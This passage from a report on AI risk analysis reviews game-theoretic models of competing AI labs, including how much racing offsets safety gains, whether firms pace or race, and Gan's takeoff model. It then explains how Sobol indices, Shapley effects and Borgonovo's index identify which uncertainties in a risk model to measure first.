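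Safer technology increases the danger when developers have been avoiding the most powerful version because of its risk, and the improvement is large enough to make them deploy it but too small to make it as safe as the weaker version. Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this for two states when neither is ahead, provided that the weaker version is very safe and moderately effective. If the states already deploy the powerful version at every stage, an improvement can't make them less cautious, so any improvement lowers the risk. Bitter enemies are more likely to be in this position, so high enmity makes safety research less likely to backfire, even though it makes a race more dangerous overall.

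They conclude that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back small safety improvements until these add up to a large one, or to work on making a less powerful version safer. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation) lets anyone try a related model.

A lagging developer's behaviour also depends on how far behind it is. A developer with no realistic chance of winning tends to give up, while one that could still win by cutting corners may do so if it hates losing enough. An alignment technique that improves the leader's product could therefore raise or lower R, depending on whether the rival can still catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with volunteers provided only weak evidence on this point.

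These two models show under what conditions developers respond and in which direction. Neither includes calendar time or a safety research programme, so an analyst can't use them to estimate how much of the safety gain from faster alignment progress developers would offset.

### Gan's model, step by step

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, preprint, November 2026) tries to estimate how much of a safety gain competing developers give back. It models three AI laboratories during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

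Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. The lab chooses the share for capability research, x, and customers get the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab decides.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and grows according to

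growth of F = φ(F) × (x × computing power)^0.5

The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period as AI does more of the work. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace. A lab that puts half its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months. One that puts in a quarter finishes in 22.1 months, only about four months later, because it reaches each new level of capability later, when it has more chips.

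Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at a steady 0.086 a month. This knowledge lowers the monthly hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level.

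The labs compete for a commercial prize. A lab that finishes in month T wins it with a probability proportional to e^(−κT), where κ sets how much finishing early helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Among three labs that would otherwise finish together, a one-year lead raises a lab's chance of winning from one in three to 55 percent.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. Each lab picks the research share that maximises the product of the probability that no catastrophe happens, a discount for finishing late, and the lab's expected value, including its chance at the prize.

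The solution is a rule for when to accept one more month of delay. Gan defines the *value of a month*, V, as the amount by which a further month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. A racing lab accepts the month if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total potential gain, which Gan sets at one half. The first term, 0.75 percent, is the discount rate multiplied by three, because a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. The second term, 7.5 percent, is the business that lab would lose to its rivals. Delay therefore has to remove about 8.3 percent a month before a lab will wait.

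If a rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab pulls ahead or falls behind, and the labs jointly accept a month of delay when V is at least r, which is 0.25 percent. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule that suits them best take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

### What the labs do with better safety research

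Now let an advance make safety research 1.25 times as productive. If the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise it to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66. With one more decimal place,

offset = (66.1 − 63.0) / (75.0 − 63.0) = 3.1 / 12.0 = 26%

| Productivity of safety research | Research share chosen | Risk at the old speed | Risk at the new speed | Offset |
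|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 33% |
| 2 times | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

Gan gives the range as 26 to 34 percent, and the slight difference comes from rounding. The offset stops growing in the last row because the labs are already putting 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the other 5 percent is committed to safety.

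The labs speed up because V falls. When safety research is more productive, each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the hazard still to come, but that hazard is smaller. At a 50 percent research share, the second effect is slightly stronger, so V drops just below 8.3 percent. The last month of delay is then no longer worth it to a racing lab, and all three labs speed up until V is back at 8.3 percent.

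The size of the offset depends slightly on the unit. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so differences shrink at the top of the scale. Measured in cumulative hazard, the three offsets are 22, 27 and 20 percent. An analyst who uses an offset in another model should check that model's unit.

Increasing safety effort has much the same result as making that effort more productive. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent. Gan doesn't report what the risk would be if the labs kept to their old speed, but under his equations it is about 46 percent, so faster development again offsets 26 percent of the safety gain.

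Agreeing on speed lowers risk far more in this model. With the same 25 percent safety share, labs under a common rule would face a risk of 4.1 percent. Even a modest rule that delayed the end of the takeoff period by at most twelve months would cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent. That is close to the 44 percent the labs would face if they raced but doubled the productivity of safety research.

The rule has to bind every lab, because if one lab alone slows to the agreed pace, its rivals cut research only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in his model each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

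### A case where the labs slow down

In one case, Gan's figures also show an offset with the opposite sign, although he doesn't present it that way. If safety research were only three quarters as productive as he assumes, a month of delay would achieve too little for the labs to wait. They would race at the 95 percent limit, with an 89.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

If safety research improves to the assumed level and the labs keep their research share at 95 percent, the risk falls by 7.7 points to 81.4 percent. But the improvement also gives the labs a reason to wait, so they cut their research share to 50 percent, which lowers the risk by another 6.4 points to 75.0 percent. Their response adds to the safety gain instead of reducing it, so the offset is −83 percent.

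Whether labs speed up when safety research improves depends on how good that research already was. The improvement gives them more reason to wait if the research was weak, and less if it was strong. Gan's starting value is close to the point where the effect reverses, and nobody has measured where real safety research falls relative to that point.

### How much of this depends on the assumptions?

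Gan takes the 18-month and 75 percent targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that they are not estimates. He also assumes that labs put half their computing power into research, and then chooses the κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain labs that race this fast, given his other assumptions, but it can't be evidence that competition is strong.

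The choice of κ matters because races are more dangerous when an early finish counts for more. If it counted half as much, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it counted twice as much, they would race at the limit and the risk would be 81 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning.

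The model leaves out two things that matter for judging alignment techniques. First, labs can't choose how much computing power to put into safety. Gan holds that share constant because customers contribute nothing to a lab's pay-off in the model, so a lab free to choose would simply move the customers' computing power into safety. Second, customers bring in no revenue, so the model has no link from alignment to deployment. When labs respond to better safety research by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, the share for customers drops from 45 to 34 percent, which doesn't reduce the lab's pay-off. A real lab would lose sales, which should make it speed up less. But a better-aligned product would sell better and pay for more chips. The model includes neither effect, so its estimate of the offset covers only racing.

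The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice. In a nine-month takeoff, for example, the danger per month is so high that getting through the period faster greatly reduces exposure. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would then do better by slowing almost to a halt or by racing at full speed. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard that falls on others are then enough to make labs race faster than 50 percent even without a prize.

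Many people would put the risk well below 75 percent, so Gan repeats the main results with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month at which racing labs stop waiting | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| The same, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

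Racing labs still go much faster than a common rule would allow, but the rule now reduces risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The claim that the contest for the prize explains most of the gap is weaker. Labs race because they want the prize and because each bears only part of the hazard it adds, and how much of the gap each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first. At 25 percent, the prize explains less than half of the gap when averaged over both orders.

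Gan reports no offset for the 25 percent case, but his equations imply one. Lowering the baseline risk multiplies the hazard at every stage by the same factor, about 0.21. V shrinks by that factor, and so does the 8.3 percent hurdle, because he refits κ to keep the labs at 50 percent research. The labs should therefore respond to better safety research exactly as before. When safety research is 1.25 times as productive, they raise their research share to 61 percent, and the risk falls from 25.0 to 20.1 percent, rather than to the 18.6 percent it would reach if they stayed at 50 percent research. The offset is 23 percent in this case, and 28 and 22 percent for the larger improvements.

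The offset thus persists under the lower baseline, as long as κ is refitted. If the prize stayed as attractive as in the 75 percent case while the danger fell, the labs would already be racing at the limit. They could not speed up in response to better safety research, so the offset would be zero.

### More money for safety, or more for speed

An alignment technique that increases sales also gives the developer more to spend. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what firms do with extra resources. In their model, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it gets there first.

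More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of catastrophe once it arrives depends on the number of firms. With few firms, achieving AGI has a positive expected value, and extra resources can make it safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above a critical number, firms rush so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, and extra resources make it more dangerous.

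Firms keep racing even when they risk a catastrophe. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The article also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

Rivals are less accommodating in Gan's model, where their response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of a lab's value. They slow down a little if the prize is large and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times that value. Gan assumes a prize of exactly this size, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint.

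In the revenue loop described in the previous section, more income therefore need not lead to more danger. The effect depends on how many serious competitors there are and whether they still expect to gain from success. Similarly, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that subsidies aimed at careful developers don't reliably promote safety when the favoured developer is only slightly more careful than its competitors.

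### When firms pace themselves

Labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, whereas real companies can watch each other and change their minds. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to an all-out race. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, more slowly than the capability of a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm is below the threshold, but when it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

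In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level advance along the threshold together, and a firm that gets ahead eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

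The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, whenever capability is above the threshold. If both firms' profits grow at a rate of G when they race and g × G when they keep to the threshold, which rises at a fraction g of full speed, then two level firms are better off pacing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × G

Say racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of racing speed. Pacing is then better for both firms if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.8, the figure drops to 2 percent, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. (A firm might still break away to gain on its rival, so pacing together can be better for both without being an equilibrium.)

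Faster safety progress therefore favours pacing, whereas in Gan's main results it makes labs speed up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a lower hazard favours racing. An alignment technique could speed up safety progress, lower the hazard, or both. If the level of capability that firms can handle safely rises faster, they have less time to wait and lose less by holding back. They have less reason to hold back if the technique makes exceeding that level less dangerous. Even with very fast safety progress, each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

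They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems for a time before deploying them, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability made things worse. The results differ because information can hold a firm back only if its rival has a chance to respond, which a one-shot race doesn't allow.

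### Where the models agree and where they don't

In most of the models, competition makes developers move faster than they would if they chose their pace together. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that while firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, they may also wait too long in the hope of learning from a rival's experiments. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, so spreading one alignment method across the industry could encourage it if the shared method makes their technologies more alike.

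There is no agreement on how developers respond to a safety improvement:

| Model | What improves | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with a technique added | Danger at each level of precautions | Fewer precautions |
| The same | Speed lost to precautions | More precautions |
| Stafford and colleagues | Danger of the most powerful version | More use of it, past a threshold |
| Gan | Productivity of safety research, from his base value upwards | Faster development |
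| Gan | The same, from three quarters of his base value up to it | Slower development |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Danger beyond the safety threshold | Favours racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Rate at which the threshold rises | Favours pacing |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things as an improvement. Developers take more risk when a technique makes haste less dangerous, and less risk when it makes care or delay more worthwhile. More productive safety research does both, so Gan's labs can take more risk or less. Before deciding whether alignment work would increase or reduce racing, an analyst should therefore ask what the technique would change for a developer considering cutting corners. For instance, a method for quickly spotting a misaligned system would make checking less work, while a method that made unchecked systems somewhat less likely to be misaligned would make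 skipping the checks more tempting.

### A calculated value for R

Gan's offset can replace the guess that R rises to 0.30. If competition between developers offsets 26 to 34 percent of the direct effect of halving M, R has to rise from 0.20 to between 0.24 and 0.26. The assumed rise to 0.30 was about twice as large as this calculation supports.

Gan's result applies only loosely here because all three of Gan's labs benefit from the better safety research, while only the leader does in the five-event model. A rival that falls behind may respond more strongly than one whose own systems have also become safer. With R at 0.25, and with deployment and capability rising as before to 0.80 and 0.36, total risk is 0.0536, which is lower than the earlier 0.0586 but higher than the 0.0462 with no technique. The total would stay above 0.0462 even if the rival didn't respond at all, so in this example,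 whether the technique raises or lowers risk depends more on deployment and capability than on the size of the rival's response.

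## Which uncertainties decide whether the net effect is good or bad?

The size of every link in the five-event model is uncertain, and a funder can rarely pay to study them all, so an analyst needs to know which one to measure first. *Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the uncertain inputs over their whole ranges and works out how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each. The differential importance measure instead divides up a small planned change in risk and treats the model's numbers as known.

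### First-order and total indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced the most widely used indices in the early 1990s. They use variance, the average squared distance of a result from its mean. For a result Y and an uncertain input Xᵢ, the *first-order index* is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when the analyst knows only Xᵢ. If that average varies a lot with Xᵢ, the index is high. The index equals the share of the variance that the analyst can expect to remove by learning Xᵢ alone.

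The *total index* is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | every input except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every input except Xᵢ were known. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that when the inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1. Any shortfall comes from interactions between inputs, and an input's total index exceeds its first-order index by the share of the variance due to interactions that involve it.

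*A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) applies the first-order formula to machinery. Y is the lifetime of the whole system and each input is the lifetime of one component, so the index measures how well an engineer could predict when the system will fail from when one component fails.

### Uncertainty about risk and uncertainty about the technique

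An analyst can easily compute these indices for the wrong result. Suppose she doesn't know whether the base value of C in the five-event model is 0.10 or 0.50, or whether the technique's three side effects are all absent or all at full strength. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Base value of C | Side effects | Risk without the technique | Risk with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Absent | 0.0154 | 0.0107 | −0.0047 |
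| 0.10 | Full | 0.0154 | 0.0195 | +0.0041 |
| 0.50 | Absent | 0.0770 | 0.0535 | −0.0235 |
| 0.50 | Full | 0.0770 | 0.0977 | +0.0207 |

She can now calculate the indices for three results: the risk with the technique, the change in risk the technique causes, and whether that change is an increase (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Source of variance | Risk with the technique | Change in risk | Whether risk rises |
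|---|---|---|---|
| Base value of C | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Strength of side effects | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0 |

As in the value-of-information example, learning C would not help her decide whether to adopt the technique, because the sign of the effect depends entirely on the side effects. If she looked only at the risk with the technique, she would recommend research on C, which accounts for 78 percent of the variance in that risk. C still affects the size of the change, which is five times as large when C is 0.50, so its total index for the change is 0.31 although its first-order index is close to zero.

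*The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, distinguishes using sensitivity analysis to find the new data that would reduce uncertainty most from using it to support a choice between options. Fussell-Vesely importance does neither, since it ranks events by their share of existing risk. That ranking can also be uncertain, so *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) proposes sampling the model's inputs many times and recording how often each component outranks another. In the five-event model, M outranks R when M × D is greater than R × N. If M were equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, its average would still be 0.20, but it would outrank R only half the time.

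To find out what decides a technique's effect, the analyst has to compute the indices for the difference it makes:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input, including the size of each link.
2. Compute risk without the technique, then compute it again with the technique, using the same draws.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second, and record the difference and its sign.
4. Repeat this many times, and calculate the indices for the difference and for the sign.

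Using the same draws in both runs ensures that they differ only because of the technique. In the example above, separate draws would make the variance of the difference about eight times as large, mostly because one run might have C at 0.10 and the other at 0.50. She would then need about eight times as many pairs of runs to estimate the average effect equally well.

### Links that look harmless one at a time

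In the next case, C's base value is again 0.30, and each of the three side effects is independently either absent or at full strength. The technique still halves M.

| Side effects at full strength | Change in total risk |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0141 |
| Capability only | −0.0077 |
| Deployment only | −0.0056 |
| Racing only | −0.0056 |
| Capability and deployment | +0.0025 |
| Capability and racing | +0.0026 |
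| Deployment and racing | +0.0026 |
| All three | +0.0124 |

No single side effect makes the technique harmful, but any two together do. An analyst who tested each one alone would conclude that the technique was safe, even though it raises risk in half of the eight cases.

For the size of the change, the first-order indices are 0.35 for deployment, 0.28 for capability and 0.36 for racing. They add up to 0.99, so interactions hardly matter. For the sign of the change, each link has a first-order index of 0.25, and the remaining quarter of the variance comes from the interaction of all three. Learning that deployment responds at full strength raises the chance of harm from 50 to 75 percent, and learning that it doesn't respond lowers the chance to 25 percent. For a yes-or-no result like this, an analyst should also look at total indices, which include interactions and are 0.50 for every link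 here.

Similarly, reliability engineers often want to know whether a structure fails rather than by how much. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) studies *target* indices, which measure how much each input affects whether a result crosses a threshold, such as the point of failure.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses the paired method but doesn't compute Sobol indices. It simulates companies adopting AI with and without insurance against the resulting losses, keeping the companies, vendors and random seed the same in both runs. Its sensitivity check makes fourteen changes to the model, one at a time, such as to the price of insurance or the severity of AI failures. In every case, insurance is a protective measure that increases deployment, raising adoption by 3.85 to 12.59 percentage points. The pairing is good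 practice, but changing one thing at a time can't rule out the pattern in the table above, where only a combination of changes reverses the result.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

With eight cases, an analyst can calculate the indices exactly. For larger models, she can use *pick-freeze*. She makes two independent tables of random draws, A and B, and runs the model on each row of A. For each row, she then runs the model again, keeping one input's value from A and taking the others from B. The two runs share only that input, so the correlation between their results across rows estimates the input's first-order index.

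To estimate the total index, she does the opposite. She keeps the row from A and replaces only the input in question:

Tᵢ ≈ average of (result before − result after)² / (2 × Var(Y))

If replacing the input hardly changes the result, whatever the other inputs happen to be, she can safely fix it at a typical value.

Estimating a single index takes 2n runs, where n is the number of rows in each table. For a model with p inputs, *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives a total of (p + 1)n runs for all the first-order indices, and 2ᵖn runs for the indices of every possible combination of inputs. With ten inputs and a thousand rows, that is 11,000 runs for the first-order indices and about a million for every combination. The five-event model would finish either in moments, but a system dynamics simulation that took a minute per run would need about a week for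 11,000 runs and nearly two years for a million.

When each run takes a lot of computation, modellers usually build an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs, and use it to calculate the indices. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), for example, builds one from 1,000 runs of a model of material strength.

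### When deployment and capability rise together

So far we have treated the uncertain inputs as independent, but a technique's side effects probably aren't. If a technique makes a system much more capable, the developer will probably also deploy the system more widely. The leader's pathway is simple enough to show how this dependence affects the indices.

The pathway's probability is M × D × C, so the logarithm of its change is a sum:

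Y = −a + b + c

Here a is the alignment gain, b is the deployment response and c is the capability response, all in natural logarithms. Their means are 0.69, 0.47 and 0.18, which correspond to halving M, multiplying D by 1.6 and multiplying C by 1.2. We assume that all three are normally distributed, with variances of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and that b and c have a correlation of 0.5. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

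The mean of Y is −0.04. Its variance is 0.17, which is the sum of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, plus 0.03 because b and c tend to rise together. There is therefore about a 0.46 probability that risk rises on this pathway.

| Uncertain quantity | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment gain, a | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Deployment response, b | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Capability response, c | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
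| Sum before rounding | 1.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices now add up to more than 1, so they no longer divide up the variance. Learning b also reveals something about c, and vice versa, so each index includes part of the other's contribution. The total indices instead leave out this shared part, because an analyst who already knows b can partly predict c, which leaves little for c to explain.

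*Shapley effects* divide the variance fairly between correlated inputs. An input's Shapley effect is the share of the variance that learning it removes, averaged over all the orders in which an analyst could learn the inputs. SaferAI's attribution of cyber risk averages over orders in the same way, but divides up an increase in risk instead of a variance. If the analyst learns b before c, b removes 0.72 of the variance and c removes only 0.04. If she learns c first, c removes 0.37 and b removes 0.40. The averages are 0.56 for b and 0.21 for c. The alignment gain is independent of both, so it removes 0.24 whenever she learns it.

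Art Owen brought this idea from game theory into sensitivity analysis in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, argued for using it with dependent inputs and named the method. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, explain its advantages over extensions of the variance decomposition behind Sobol's indices to such inputs. Those extensions can give an input negative importance, ranking it below an input the model doesn't use, and they fail even for correlated normal variables. Shapley effects are never negative, always add up to the whole variance, and don't change if the analyst rescales an input, for example by measuring deployment in users instead of thousands of users.

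However, Iooss and Prieur (2017) show in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model doesn't use it. If the result equals one input, and a second input has a correlation of ρ with it, the second input's effect is ρ²/2, or about 40 percent of the total when ρ is 0.9. This makes some sense if the goal is to learn about the result, since the second input is a good proxy. But it would mislead a funder looking for something to change, because changing the proxy would not change the result.

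The analyst could also treat b and c as a group, which avoids dividing the credit between them. Learning both would remove 0.76 of the variance, and learning a would remove the other 0.24. Indices for groups add up properly in this way as long as the groups are independent of one another. This is enough if one study would measure both responses anyway, but it doesn't show which to choose if she can measure only one.

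### What to measure first

The first-order index is more useful for that choice than the Shapley effect, because it measures what she would gain by learning one quantity while still unsure about the others. Iooss and Prieur likewise recommend Shapley effects mainly for finding inputs that an analyst can safely fix, and less for deciding which to study first.

The value of information gives a further check. Although risk on the pathway is more likely to fall than to rise, the average result is a 4.6 percent rise, because the bad outcomes are further from zero than the good ones. An analyst who cares about expected risk on this pathway would therefore reject the technique. If she could first learn b exactly, she would adopt the technique when b turned out low and reject it otherwise, which would make expected risk 12 percent lower than if she never adopted it. The corresponding figures are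 8 percent for learning c and 6 percent for learning a. Shapley effects put a slightly ahead of c, but c is worth more to learn because it also says something about b. (This advantage disappears if the assumed correlation between them isn't real.)

All these measures put the deployment response first, so in this example it is the quantity to measure first.

About 23 percent of the draws from the normal distribution put b above 0.69, which is impossible because deployment can at most double. If the analyst caps b at 0.69, the chance that risk rises drops only from 0.46 to 0.44, and the deployment response remains the most important uncertainty, with a first-order index of about 0.64. But the average result changes from a 4.6 percent rise in risk to a 1.6 percent fall, so she should now adopt the technique if she can learn nothing more.

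### Results with a long tail

Variance also gives a lot of weight to extreme results, which makes it awkward to use for rare catastrophes. When Murray and colleagues studied AI-assisted cyberattacks, they found that experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Multiplying several such quantities produces a few enormous results and many small ones.

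Suppose that three factors in such a model have the same pattern as a, b and c, but with standard deviations five times as large. The first-order indices remain 0.24, 0.72 and 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, but drop to 0.02, 0.29 and 0.05 when calculated from the risk itself. Most of the variance in the risk itself comes from rare draws in which several factors are extreme together, and knowing one factor does little to predict when this will happen. The analyst's conclusion about how much each factor matters would depend on whether she took logarithms first.

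In 2007, Borgonovo proposed an index that avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions:

δᵢ = ½ × E[area between the density of Y and its density when Xᵢ is known]

The index is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution of results, and a higher value means a bigger change. Taking logarithms of the result doesn't change the index, because it stretches or squeezes the axis but leaves the area between the two curves the same.

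Borgonovo's index also detects inputs that affect the distribution of risk without changing its average. Suppose risk is 5 percent if a regulator is strong, and equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent if the regulator is weak. The average is 5 percent either way, so the regulator's strength has a first-order index of 0. If strong and weak regulators are equally likely, Borgonovo's index is 0.50 (using probabilities in place of densities), because learning the regulator's strength always rules out some risk levels.

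Whether this is an advantage depends on the decision. Information that leaves the average risk the same is of no use to a funder who only wants to minimise expected risk, but it is useful to a regulator who wants to keep the chance of a 9 percent risk low.

### Inspecting welds

Iooss and Prieur tested Shapley effects on a real safety problem at EDF, the French electricity company. Engineers there use ultrasound to look for defects in welds, and a simulation predicts how strong an echo a defect will produce. The simulation's eleven uncertain inputs are four elastic properties of the metal and its grain orientation in seven regions of the weld.

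Welding makes the grain orientations in different regions depend on one another, with correlations as high as 0.96. An earlier study, which used 6,000 simulation runs, treated the inputs as independent. Iooss and Prieur accounted for the dependence but were limited to 500 runs, so they fitted an emulator and evaluated it 300,000 times. The emulator predicted 87 percent of the variation in the results, compared with 25 percent for a linear model.

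The orientations in two regions each accounted for more than 20 percent of the variance, and the orientation in a third region accounted for 11 percent. Three of the elastic properties each accounted for less than 3 percent, and together they accounted for about 6 percent. When Iooss and Prieur fixed those three at their average values, the variance of the emulator's results fell by 5.3 percent, close to the 6 percent implied by the Shapley effects. Engineers could therefore stop refining those three inputs without losing much precision.

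The earlier study had put one of the three above 9 percent, so an analyst who relied on it might have spent money measuring a property that hardly mattered. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the earlier study used total Sobol indices rather than Shapley effects, but they show that how analysts treat correlation can change which research looks worthwhile.

Shapley effects used to take a great deal of computation for models with many inputs. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that reduce the work from k! × k to 2ᵏ for k inputs. For the eleven inputs of the weld model, this is a reduction from about 439 million to 2,048. *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) proposes a shortcut that takes less computation by treating a complicated model as linear with normally distributed inputs and calculating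 the effects by formula, as in the leader's pathway.

### Will AI research speed itself up?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the clearest recent use of Sobol indices in AI forecasting. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers, just because AI systems improve AI research. This matters for the link to C because a small capability side effect would grow if this feedback loop were strong enough.

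In Tadepalli's model, two things have to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. The explosion happens only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

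efficiency returns = g / r

capability returns = k × s × h / [(1 − σ) × r]

Tadepalli estimated ranges for the six inputs and drew 200,000 combinations from them, treating the inputs as independent. Growth rates are in natural-logarithm units per year.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| r, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
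| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ, how easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| s, software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

(The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time.)

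An explosion happened in 49 percent of the draws. The indices here measure what drives the variance in this yes-or-no result, just as the earlier ones did for the sign of a technique's effect. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Learning efficiency growth alone would remove 45 percent of the variance, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent must come from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Better data on efficiency growth would therefore reduce the variance more than better data on any other single input, but more than half of the variance would remain.

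Tadepalli does not present the 49 percent as a probability, because the ranges summarize noisy published estimates. The indices depend on those ranges too. Estimates of efficiency growth run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which helps explain why efficiency has the highest index. The time horizon's index of zero depends on a narrow range taken from the trend since 2023. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, a growth rate of about 1.29 a year, which is outside that range. A wider range might not change much, because a rate of 1.29 would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.3, still well above 1.

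The choice of range would matter more in the leader's pathway. Doubling the standard deviation of the alignment gain from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the gain's first-order index from 0.24 to 0.55 and lower the deployment response's index from 0.72 to 0.42. The analyst would then study alignment first, although nothing about the technique had changed. An analyst who is overconfident about an input gives it too low an index and may never collect the data that would correct her.

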